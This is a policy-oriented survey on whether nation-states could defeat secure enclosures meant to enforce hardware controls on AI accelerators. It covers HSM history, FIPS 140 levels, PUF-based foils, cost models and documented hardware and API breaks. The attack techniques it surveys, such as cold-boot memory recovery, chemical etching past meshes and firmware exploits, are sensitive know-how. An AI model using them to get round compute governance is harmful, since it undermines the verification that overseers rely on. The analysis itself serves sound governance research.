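# Whether states could defeat the best secure enclosures, and what each device would cost them

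## What a secure enclosure does, and what counts as defeating it

A secure enclosure is a protective shell around a chip, a circuit board or a whole rack of computers. It resists physical intrusion, shows afterwards that someone broke in, or reacts during the break-in. For decades, banks have kept the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers in secure enclosures that store and use cryptographic keys and destroy them if anyone opens the case. The idea is older than electronics. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) mentions weighted naval codebooks that a crew could throw overboard, and an American wartime cipher machine that carried its own thermite charges.

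More recently, researchers in AI policy and hardware security have proposed similar enclosures for AI accelerators, the data-centre chips (with their memory and boards) that train and run AI models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a workshop report, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define several easily confused terms. A tamper-resistant device costs more to tamper with, which deters some attackers but perhaps not others. A tamper-evident device may not stop anyone, but an inspector can see afterwards that someone has tampered with it. A tamper-respondent device detects tampering and immediately erases its secrets or disables itself. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat. The same device can therefore be tamper-proof against a burglar but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence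 service.

### Why the owner is the expected attacker

An enclosure around an accelerator is usually meant to protect a hardware control, which is a rule on the accelerator's use that the hardware itself reports on or enforces. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes one such control, an operating licence, in which a security module blocks the accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a key. Other controls would count the arithmetic an accelerator performs or report its location. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) put a "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator to check its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure around the accelerator so that nobody can bypass the processor.

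All of these restrict the party that owns the device. A bank wants its HSM's enclosure to hold, but a government that has changed its mind about a treaty limiting its AI training wants to defeat the enclosures on its accelerators. It has the accelerators in its own buildings, so it can work on them unobserved for months and ruin a few for practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls this threat qualitatively different from the one that software controls face, because the attacker physically possesses the device.

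Much of the existing work on chip security, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, protects users from outsiders, but a secure enclosure may have to resist its own users. Some processors already contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator, but O'Gara and colleagues judge its physical security inadequate against an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. CNAS makes the same criticism of commercial on-chip security in general. It uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, whether a company dodging a regulation or a hostile state.

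### The parts of a tamper-respondent enclosure

Manufacturers added defences to HSMs one at a time, usually because someone had found a way past the previous one. According to Anderson, the power line to the key memory in the earliest models ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing, so manufacturers added tilt switches and photocells, which detect light inside the box. A maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

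By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts away from the core and set the core in potting, a block of hard, opaque material such as epoxy. Potting slows an attacker and tends to preserve marks of the attempt. But it can't detect an attack, and a patient attacker with some unsupervised time can get through it.

The sensing mesh fills that gap with a conductor that runs back and forth through the enclosure wall, so closely spaced that a drill or blade is likely to break or short it. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance and raises the alarm when the value jumps. IBM's ABYSS system of the mid-1980s used loops of thin nichrome wire in epoxy. The later IBM 4758 had four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conductor in a urethane sheet, potted in a chemically similar substance to make the conductor hard to find for an attacker cutting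 in. Anderson and his students never worked out how to attack the 4758's hardware.

The 4758 had a layer of solid aluminium shielding inside its mesh. Working electronics give off radio signals and draw power in patterns that can reveal a key, and an outsider can measure both without opening the device. The shielding blocks the radio signals, and a filter on the power supply removes the frequencies that could reveal the key. The shield sits inside the mesh because an attacker could cut a slot in an outer shield, and the slot would act as an antenna.

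Temperature and radiation sensors are there because memory can keep its contents after the power is cut. Below about −20 °C, static RAM can hold its contents for several seconds without power, so an attacker who chills the device may still find the keys there after the alarm has cut the supply. Ionising radiation can burn the contents into the memory, and so can storing the same data for years. In one security module that had run for years on the same master keys, about 90% of the relevant memory bits came up with their old values when the power returned. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for lasers, voltage glitches and the rate of temperature change, spread out so that no single sensor is worth disabling.

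All this has to work while the device is switched off or sitting in a crate, so a tamper-respondent enclosure normally depends on a backup battery. When a sensor trips, the alarm circuit erases the secret keys, a step engineers call zeroization. If one master key encrypts all the other secrets, the circuit only needs to erase that key, because the others are unreadable without it.

Each sensor also causes false alarms. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive being shipped by air. Anderson and his colleagues bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Military equipment must tolerate anything from −55 °C to +155 °C, which leaves little room for a cold alarm.

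### A key made from the enclosure itself

The battery is itself a weakness because it wears out and limits the conditions the device can withstand. A physically unclonable function (PUF) offers a way to avoid using one. It derives a cryptographic key from measurements of small manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce on purpose. Many PUFs measure a chip's memory cells and do not protect the chip's surroundings, whereas an enclosure PUF measures the shell around the chip.

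Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe a foil enclosure that wraps around a circuit board. The foil measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres from the next. Wherever electrodes on the two layers cross, they form a tiny capacitor. The absolute capacitances depend too much on features that vary across the whole foil, such as its thickness, so the circuit measures the difference between the capacitances that two transmitting electrodes form with the same receiving electrode. Eight pairs of transmitting electrodes and 16 receiving electrodes give 128 values, which together contain an estimated maximum of 560 bits of randomness.

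At each start-up, a microcontroller measures the foil, computes the key from the measurements, and uses it to decrypt the device's other secrets. While the device is off, the key exists only in the shape of the foil, so no battery is needed to protect it. A hole 300 micrometres across destroys two electrodes and about 80 bits of the randomness, so the microcontroller can no longer compute the correct key.

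The device must still produce the correct key whenever the enclosure has not been breached. Across a set of 115 flat covers that work on the same principle, the capacitance values had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads. Measurement noise added 1.7 femtofarads, which is tolerable, but warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C moved some values by about 20 femtofarads. The device therefore needs an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key from slightly wrong readings. A code strong enough to correct the errors caused by heat may also correct those caused by a small drill hole, and the device would then recover the key despite the breach. Garb and colleagues propose a "wiretap code", which recovers the key from readings with ordinary noise but does not give an attacker with drill-damaged readings enough information to do the same. In simulation it gave 100 bits of security from a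 secret of 306 bits, so an attacker who had drilled in would still face something like 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities.

A PUF does not fully replace active sensing. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks on a running device, and that the derived key then passes through wires and registers where a probe might read it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the foil to derive the key at start-up, then, once the device has mains power, switching the same circuit to watch for intrusion and delete the key if it detects any.

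### Levels of protection and classes of attacker

The usual yardstick for such devices is FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. It has had four levels since 1994. *Physical Security* (2024), by the chipmaker AMD, summarizes the physical requirements of the current version, FIPS 140-3, as follows.

| Level | Physical protection | In the terms above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | No special protection |
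| 2 | Tamper evidence, and opaque material that hides the inner workings | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong or hard enclosure; detection and immediate key erasure at removable covers and doors; resistance to probing through openings | Tamper-respondent at the doors |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; protection against abnormal operating conditions and induced faults | Tamper-respondent throughout |

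Level 4 is much more than one step above Level 3. According to Anderson, IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. Experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, and many of the better commercial products were designed to meet an unofficial "3.5". FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019 and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, all certificates under the previous version moved to a historical list in September 2026.

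Even Level 4 certification does not establish that a module can resist a government. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994), which created the four levels, covered only unclassified data and gave hackers, organised crime and economic competitors as examples of attackers. NIST aimed to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and warned that a conforming module might still be insecure. That aim suits a bank, which can estimate its possible loss, but it is harder to bound what a state could gain from a large stock of unrestricted accelerators. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, notes that FIPS 140-3 did not explicitly include nation-states in its scope. It lists a specification for tamper resistance against nation-states, and an accelerator module built to that specification, among projects still to be done.

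The classic ranking of attackers comes from a 1991 IBM paper that accompanied the company's 4753 module. Class 1 attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment. Class 2 are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialist training and good instruments, and may have access to most of the system. Class 3 are "funded organisations", which can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced tools and recruit insiders. IBM designed the early 4753 to stop Class 2 attackers and the later 4758 to stop Class 3.

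Anderson calls the scheme a bit dated, since clever outsiders now rent the equipment of funded organisations. A worse fault for this report is that Class 3 includes university security teams and commercial rivals as well as national laboratories, so a product that has resisted "Class 3 attackers" may never have been tested against a state. Ansari instead separates companies that want to avoid costs or reporting, well-resourced groups outside government, and nation-states with specialised semiconductor laboratories.

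### Three things an attacker may want

Someone who opens an HSM nearly always wants what is stored in it. An attacker may want something else from an accelerator, and an enclosure can protect against one aim but not another.

*Reading out a secret.* The secret inside the enclosure might be the weights of a valuable AI model (the numbers produced by training) or the attestation key, which a device uses to prove its identity and state to others. Anyone who copies that key can sign false reports in the device's name. If a hardware control only reports and does not block anything, a cheating owner may need nothing more than the key.

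One way to defeat an enclosure is to *remove a restriction while the accelerator keeps working*. A state doing this wants to use the accelerator's computing power without the licence check or the counter, and has no interest in the device's secrets for their own sake. The accelerator must still be able to run for years in a data centre afterwards, so this is more demanding than extracting a key from a device that can then be thrown away.

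To do either undetected, the attacker must also leave the shell looking and behaving as before, or substitute a convincing copy. A PUF enclosure makes substitution hard because a different shell gives a different key. Petrie and Aarne suggest making undetected attacks harder still by having every accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating any that stops.

### Why erasing keys may not be enough

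Erasing the keys protects well against theft, because without them a thief cannot decrypt the model weights or sign attestations. It does much less to stop an owner who wants the accelerator's computing power, because the processor can still do arithmetic without the keys.

Designers can try to make erasing the key disable the accelerator too. They can encrypt the firmware (built-in low-level code) that the accelerator needs to start, so that only that key decrypts it. O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting the key the accelerator needs to boot, or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker. Many devices share the same firmware, so an attacker needs only one working copy to get them all running again, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Calibration constants differ between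 devices, but someone with the calibration procedure can work them out again.

That leaves destroying the chip, and there are several proposals for doing it:

- Overvoltage: capacitors that charge during normal operation discharge into critical circuits when a sensor trips and burn them out, a method that engineers could add to existing boards.
- Antifuses: thousands or millions of tiny links across the chip, open when it leaves the factory, close permanently under high voltage and leave it inoperable, which requires the chip's designers to build them in from the start.
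- Reactive films: a small electrical pulse ignites a thin layer of nanothermite on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys the circuits beneath.

O'Gara and colleagues also cite research on releasing acid onto the silicon and on shattering it with a material that expands when heated. These methods are not outlandish by military standards. Anderson describes memory chips potted in steel cans with a thermite charge calculated to destroy the chip without gas escaping. But an accelerator, unlike a memory chip, is a large and expensive processor that has to run hot all day for years.

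A false alarm also does more damage when the enclosure destroys the device instead of erasing its keys. A bank whose HSM erases itself by mistake can reload the keys. But a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a false alarm, would lose about 100 of them a year, or two a week. Its operator would press for less sensitive alarms, which an intruder could more easily avoid triggering.

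### Covert and overt adversaries, fixed and marginal costs

Whether an enclosure needs to destroy anything depends partly on how much the attacker minds being caught. A covert adversary acts only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt adversary does not mind being seen breaking the rules. CNAS uses a three-level scale. "Minimally adversarial" attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. "Covertly adversarial" attackers will spend a great deal but still want to avoid discovery, and "openly adversarial" attackers will also spend a great deal but are indifferent to discovery.

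A state can move along this scale. Petrie and Aarne treat states as covert adversaries as long as a treaty only verifies what they do, because a government willing to cheat openly has no need to deceive the verifiers. A tamper-evident enclosure could be enough against a covert adversary, provided that inspectors actually check it. If the hardware must also enforce the treaty after a government has renounced it, evidence of tampering will not deter that government, so the accelerator must be inoperable before the attacker reaches the part that imposes the rule.

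Defeating an enclosure has a fixed cost and a marginal cost per device. The fixed cost is what an attacker spends once to develop an attack, which covers the laboratory, the specialists' time and the devices ruined while learning how. The marginal cost is what the attacker then spends to open each further device. It includes labour, machine time and the accelerators that do not survive, so it depends on the yield, which is the share of attempts that leave a working, unlocked device.

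When breaking each additional device of a type costs almost nothing, the attack is a class break. In the standard example, satellite television, Anderson explains that pay-TV cards often shared one universal secret key, so pirates who broke a single card could counterfeit as many as they could sell. Breaking a bank card, by contrast, exposes only one account, and the thief has to start again with the next card. A hardware control on accelerators could resemble either case, depending on whether the attacker finds a flaw that software can exploit on every unit or has to take each enclosure apart by hand. The size of the enclosure also matters, because opening one shell around a rack of 72 accelerators gives the attacker access to all 72.

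The attacker's aim determines whether the fixed or the marginal cost matters more. To steal a model's weights, a state may need to open only one device, so a high fixed cost is nearly its only obstacle. To run its accelerators without a licence, it may need to open thousands or millions, as Petrie and Aarne note, and one successful attack is little evidence that it could afford to. They think states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but that the marginal cost is difficult to estimate.

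## Three views on whether enclosures hold against a state

Writers give three answers. Some expect a state to open any device it holds. Others expect it to open a few devices but not the thousands it would need. And some think an enclosure can serve its purpose even if the state opens it, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards. These views are compatible, because a state might be able to open any single enclosure, but too slowly to open 100,000 of them, and inspectors might still detect the ones it opened.

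### A state that holds the device will open it

Anderson and Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge colleague, made the case for this view in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996), 24 years before Anderson's textbook chapter. They argued that the critical question about any device is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to it. Banks could accept a fairly weak security module because they kept it in a watched computer room. Pay-TV companies and mobile phone networks could not rely on supervision, since their opponents could take home as many cards as they liked.

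Several hundred semiconductor laboratories around the world, some in universities, already had the equipment to take a chip apart layer by layer or read its signals while it ran. One Cambridge team had reverse engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such jobs usually used up about six chips. A focused ion beam (FIB) workstation, which cuts and deposits material on a chip at very small scale, cost several million dollars, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. Anderson and Kuhn thought it imprudent to assume that a chip's design or contents could be kept secret from "a capable motivated opponent". A senior agency official who read their draft agreed, and said that designers could at most impose cost and delay on attackers.

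Anderson and Kuhn also looked at how the United States protects its own nuclear weapons from theft, where money is hardly a constraint. Weapon designers trusted code locks only when they could bury the locks deep inside a large, complex weapon. They put simpler weapons in containers with sensors. Soldiers still guarded the weapons, and inspectors made unannounced visits. When tests showed that chip fragments 1 mm across survived the deliberate destruction of one control device, programmers rewrote its software to store each key in two parts, more than 1 mm apart. Anderson and Kuhn inferred that military agencies have limited confidence in tamper-resistant devices, especially portable ones, once a well-funded opponent has unsupervised access to them.

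Rohlf (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI chips in an essay comparing hardware controls to the digital locks on films and games. He thinks a state that can get hold of many devices can usually carry out two kinds of physical attack: fault injection, which disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use, and side channels, which reveal secrets through things like power use or timing. Rohlf concedes that the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's iPhones, has largely withstood attack in recent years. But he argues that a state has much more to gain from breaking a control on its AI chips than anyone has from unlocking an iPhone, and will spend accordingly. Designers should therefore assume that the state will find and use any flaw there is. It will also attack the engineers' computers and source code, and fixes will be hard to deliver to devices it holds.

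Chip makers' security claims also fit this view. Nvidia sells a trusted execution environment for its accelerators, called Confidential Computing. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, reports that systems of this kind generally treat such attacks as out of scope. This is a good reason not to rely on today's accelerators against a hostile owner, but it is weaker evidence about enclosures, because the companies designed these features to let cloud customers share machines safely, and the hardware has no purpose-built shell around it.

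The 1996 evidence deserves less weight too. Most of its attacks were on smartcards and small processors with no sensing mesh, and Anderson and Kuhn themselves called the wire winding in IBM's ABYSS work promising. The 80386 had about 275,000 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion. The agency official was talking about reading chips' contents, not about altering chips so that they keep working.

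One of their cases is less dated. A European signals agency had described a family of processors from Dallas Semiconductor as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn extracted everything from one of them in less than three months in a student laboratory, using a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. He left the physical protection intact because he had found a weakness in how the processor encrypted its memory traffic. Someone who owns the device can attack any of its weaknesses, and a strong enclosure removes only some of them.

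### A state can open some devices but not thousands

Ansari accepts that a state can defeat a single chip, and divides attackers into three tiers, each with its own standard of protection.

| Tier | Attacker | Likely attacks | What the protection must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
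| 2 | Well-resourced groups outside government, in permissive jurisdictions | Side channels and voltage glitches, against selected devices | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| 3 | States with specialised semiconductor laboratories | FIB editing, probing of opened chips, full reverse engineering, sabotage of the supply chain | Leave evidence that someone can find later |

Existing techniques, such as firmware that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it, can in principle defend against the companies. Groups in the middle tier can buy the tools they need, and Ansari thinks enclosures are better suited to resisting them than designs that scatter many small licence-checking circuits across the chip. An enclosure can concentrate its defences in one hardened perimeter, while each small circuit has little room for defences.

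States can do everything in the table, but Ansari argues that their laboratory methods do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". A state with 100,000 chips might learn a great deal from opening ten of them, but the other 99,990 would still operate under the rules.

Other writers have made the same idea a design goal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described an early version of the enclosure with a guarantee processor in *Interim Report*. They call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They wrote that ideally no adversary could get around it, even with the device in hand. Their "somewhat easier goal" was to make getting around it so expensive per device that nobody would bother.

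Even Rohlf, who is pessimistic about single devices, asks for something close to this. He wants an attacker's costs to rise at least in proportion to the number of devices, which rules out any class break, such as a software bug that every chip shares. The marginal-cost view is therefore a claim about the firmware and the licence system as much as about the physical enclosure.

Ansari does not estimate what editing a chip costs, and Ansari's judgement of "implausible" assumes specialists working by hand. Petrie and Aarne instead describe a state that has openly abandoned a treaty. It might put thousands of technical experts on the problem, then set up a systematic process for disabling the controls on one accelerator after another. Whether that works would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each device takes. As an illustration, if one technician could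 open one device in a working day, 400 technicians could open 100,000 devices in a year of 250 working days, which is a small programme by the standards of a large government. Ansari would be right if each device instead took a month of a rare expert's time.

How much a state would pay to open a chip also depends on its alternatives. A company can compare the cost of opening a chip with the price of a licence, but a government that cannot get unrestricted accelerators at any price might pay more to open a restricted one than it paid to buy it.

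Ansari worries more about states attacking the supply chain, where someone could insert a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture. The state would then pay once to compromise every device in a production run. Petrie and Aarne see a related danger in treaties, because the states that the enclosure is meant to restrain may help to design it. One of those states could steer the design towards a weakness to a laser attack that only it knows about. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the defences against tampering during design and manufacture, found that no single technique was enough, and recommended several layers. A high marginal cost for breaking in from outside is therefore useful only if the device was not already compromised when it arrived.

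### An enclosure only has to reveal the tampering

An enclosure that cannot keep a covert adversary out may still deter it. In their CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose introducing hardware controls in stages. Firmware updates that require a licence could come early. Tamper-evident devices would be a "relatively feasible next step", and could be secure enough wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. Stronger protection, developed later, would reduce the need for visits. They estimate that leading firms could harden the hardware in 18 months to four years, and say that someone would also have to track who owns the chips.

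Petrie and Aarne likewise think tamper evidence is enough to verify a treaty, though not to enforce one. Like Ansari, they argue from scale, but they think the need for secrecy, rather than money, limits the state. To cheat on a scale that matters, the state would have to open many accelerators, and a random inspection might pick any of them. It could report a few as lost, but not thousands.

The people involved may also talk. Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass pollution tests. They expect a covert state programme to involve more people, perhaps hundreds of specialists, but they point out that governments have much more practice at covert work than car companies.

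Tamper evidence is also easier to build. It probably needs no battery or means of destroying the chip, and its designers could borrow seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne still think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

Anderson and Kuhn have little faith that an enclosure can keep a state out, but they are more hopeful about detecting tampering. The only packages they knew of that were meant to withstand a well-funded opponent with unsupervised access came from arms control. One was a seismic sensor for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Engineers put the instruments in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. The package was so solid that its seismometers would probably detect any tampering,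 and inspectors could also make random visits. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a treaty can allow unsupervised access if it needs only some chance of detecting tampering, provided the construction is massive and inspectors can challenge the owner. They wrote that anyone who needs near certainty that a key will not leak "had better use explosives" and guard the device too.

Accelerators can't go into concrete, though. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the chips need fast connections to one another. They also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Technicians regularly open cabinets to make repairs, so one who opened a cabinet to tamper with it could easily pass as doing the same.

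Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. It is a poor example for their case, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. It is better evidence that a state will cheat on a large scale when it doesn't expect to be inspected.

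Some supporters of verification therefore rely less on the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that requires guards, access controls and inspections, and does not use seals, PUFs or hardware keys as the only layer of defence. Ansari takes a similar view of protection against states and, using the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model, argues that a state's attack on its own chips should leave detectable evidence. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for a treaty, whereas CNAS treats it as a step towards stronger protection.

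### How the flexHEG researchers changed their judgment

In their interim report, dated August 2024 and posted in September, the flexHEG researchers wrote that the public literature showed the best enclosures were very difficult to get around. They called it "unclear" whether states could do so, and what each further device would cost them if they could. In April 2025, flexHEG researchers Petrie and Aarne repeated the sentence about the public literature almost word for word, but wrote that states can "likely" compromise the best current enclosures. They still found the cost of each further device difficult to estimate.

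They did not point to a new attack. In the same section, they wrote that nobody had publicly broken the top-rated devices from IBM and Private Machines, a smaller manufacturer, and that it was unclear how secure these would be against state-backed attackers. That is hard to reconcile with "likely" a few pages later. The change therefore looks like a shift in expert opinion rather than a response to a published result. It still deserves some weight, because people proposing a technology have little reason to understate its security. The word "current" also leaves open the possibility that future enclosures will be better.

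Their plans became more modest over the same period. The interim report's main design used an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. By 2025 they considered tamper evidence enough for verification, and a tamper-evident enclosure was the first project on Petrie and Aarne's list of future work. In a companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) still aimed to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". But they warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and that very high physical security could take several years to reach. They imagined the first systems relying on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, with inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage to catch what the hardware missed.

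### Where the views part

Nobody has published a break of the top-rated devices, and part of the disagreement is over what that means. The devices may be very hard to open, or few people with a state's laboratory and motive may have tried. Petrie and Aarne note that IBM and Private Machines reveal little about their defences, which slows attackers but also means that outsiders have tested them less.

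Secret attacks or defences could change the answer in either direction. Intelligence services may have methods that no university has published, and Petrie and Aarne also mention rumours of American government projects with better defences than anything on sale. Anderson and Kuhn's unnamed official gives rare inside testimony, but it is thirty years old and is about chips, not enclosures.

How many devices a state must open depends on its goal, and the number can be smaller than it appears. In the network Petrie and Aarne propose, each accelerator shares keys with those it exchanges data with, so a state that compromised one could read or forge messages from its neighbours.

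For a state that wants computing power, the argument is mostly about the cost of opening each additional device, which neither Ansari nor Petrie and Aarne estimate. They disagree about whether opening enclosures would remain skilled handwork or could become a production-line process. Settling this would require measuring how many hours and machines each device takes, how many accelerators survive, and how quickly these figures improve with practice.

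Detection raises the engineering question of whether an inspector would recognise a careful repair, and the political question of whether the state would mind being caught. In a simple game-theoretic model of the political question by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement is stable if detection comes soon enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or below, the parties put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and they don't think winning is much better than keeping the present balance of power. Under those assumptions, the speed of detection matters as much as its reliability. If inspectors found every opened enclosure but took a year to do it, a government that expected to win the race in six months would have little reason to hold back.

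## Whether the best enclosures have been opened, and whether AI chips can have them

The top-rated security modules that nobody has publicly broken were developed from earlier modules that attackers broke repeatedly. The table below, based on Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, matches the defences described earlier with the attacks that got past them.

| Protection | How an attacker could get past it | What manufacturers added |
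|---|---|---|
| Lid switches that cut power to the key memory | Cut through the casing | Tilt switches and photocells |
| Tilt switches and photocells | Disable them on one maintenance visit and take the keys on the next | Potting around the core, with batteries outside it |
| Potting | Scrape it away patiently enough to reach a chip | Fine wire in the epoxy, connected to an alarm |
| Wire in epoxy | Wear the epoxy away slowly and bypass the exposed wire | A printed mesh in material of similar chemistry |
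| Memory that loses its keys without power | Freeze it, or recover values burned in over years | Temperature and radiation alarms |

Some of these attacks still work. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, used chemical etching to expose the chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a pocket device that generates login codes for online banking. The chip was still running on its battery when he reached it. Anderson concludes that someone with decent laboratory technique can attack a live circuit behind embedded wires.

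Memory is still a problem too, because static RAM without power holds its contents for minutes instead of seconds at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues recovered encryption keys from computers by chilling DRAM, the ordinary kind of working memory. Accelerators keep model weights in stacks of DRAM, so an enclosure around an accelerator would have to guard against the same attack. Testing is of limited help because how long memory holds its data varies unpredictably. A security module can pass a test with one make of memory chip and fail it with the same make bought a year later.

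### The IBM 4758

IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at Level 4 of FIPS 140, and the leading device of its kind in the early 2000s. Anderson and his students tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005. They had an extensive literature on its hardware and software, more than an attacker usually has, but they never found a way through the hardware.

Most users ran a banking application called CCA on the 4758. Anderson and his student Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send the 4758 a series of permitted commands that together made it leak PINs or keys. Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, then used such an attack to extract keys. They needed about 20 minutes with the module, the permissions of one authorised user, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing.

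Petrie and Aarne remark that an older IBM coprocessor "was broken". For the 4758, at least, the banking software was broken but the enclosure was not.

These flaws lay in commands that the banking application was supposed to accept, rather than in ordinary programming errors. IBM had formally verified the 4758's operating system, proving mathematically that it met its specification. Many of the commands existed so that the module could work with older equipment. Visa also required banks to support new operations from time to time, which introduced new weaknesses into every manufacturer's modules at once. Anderson thought most other modules were worse than IBM's.

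The same thing could happen to a hardware control whose rules keep changing. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the accelerator design he helped to propose, Dalrymple (2025) said authorities might need to update the rules as often as every ten minutes. He is confident that formal verification can produce software without exploitable bugs, and cites an American military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017. He finds protection against physical attack "less clearly possible". The 4758 is a reason to worry about the software too, because proving that code does what its designers intended doesn't make it secure if the design itself is unsafe.

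### Certified devices that failed

Shop payment terminals were much easier to break than the 4758. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson examined two certified and widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. With cheap equipment and basic technical skills, they could tap the connection between a customer's card and the terminal, and record the card's details and PIN. The tamper sensors mostly worked as intended, but the designers had protected that connection poorly, so an attacker didn't have to defeat the sensors.

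Full-size HSMs have also failed without being opened. Bond, Murdoch and Daniel Cvrček reverse engineered the software of the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 and found code that let an unauthenticated user introduce a key and then use it to approve the export of live keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto SafeNet model by feeding malformed inputs to the emulator in its development kit. They confirmed the flaw on a real HSM and wrote code that installed their own firmware, which survived restarts and could download every secret in the module. Since other units of the same model would run the same flawed software, this was close to a class break.

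Critics of FIPS 140 had complained for years that it did not cover flaws of this kind or attacks through a module's permitted commands. Certification also doesn't guarantee an elaborate enclosure. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat and colleagues (2021) looked at the public documents for the HSM behind Amazon's cloud key service, which described a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal tamper switch. That is close to the first row of the table above.

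None of these attacks went through a Level 4 shell. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the best modules in banking and government "withstand all known types of physical attack". He said they are defeated only when people run insecure software on them or rely on insecure devices to communicate with them. An owner who wants to get round a hardware control can also exploit insecure software.

### Few products have the highest rating

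In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues named IBM and Private Machines as companies that sold modules certified at Level 4 of the current standard, FIPS 140-3. More recent announcements from other large manufacturers have mostly concerned Level 3. Utimaco (2026) announced in May that its general-purpose HSM had reached Level 3, and described that product and its payment HSM as certified at "the highest current FIPS levels". Yet Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* calls Level 4 the gold standard and the only level meant for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* reports a Level 3 rating for a module that Thales TCT sells for protecting sensitive American government systems.

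A module's overall rating can understate its physical protection, because it is the lowest level the module receives in any area. A Level 3 product may therefore have Level 4 physical protection. In September 2026 the older FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list, which changed what American agencies can buy but did not make any existing module easier to open.

Few Level 4 products exist, probably because demand is low. Most HSMs sit in guarded computer rooms, where Level 3 is enough. An accelerator in a hostile state's data centre would have no friendly guards, so it would need at least Level 4.

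### Newer designs and their tests

Vincent Immler and colleagues developed battery-free enclosures in which the device computes its key from the foil around it. Battery-backed meshes must save power, so they take fairly crude readings. They may also depend on a single alarm connection on the circuit board, which an attacker could cut or feed with a false signal. An attacker gains nothing by disabling the alarm on a switched-off device in a foil enclosure.

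Immler and colleagues made the 115 flat covers mentioned earlier. In 2019 they reported using ordinary flexible circuit-board technology to make them and putting them through physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, which is below the 4758's rating. Immler also co-wrote the workshop report by O'Gara and colleagues, which proposes adapting such enclosures to AI hardware.

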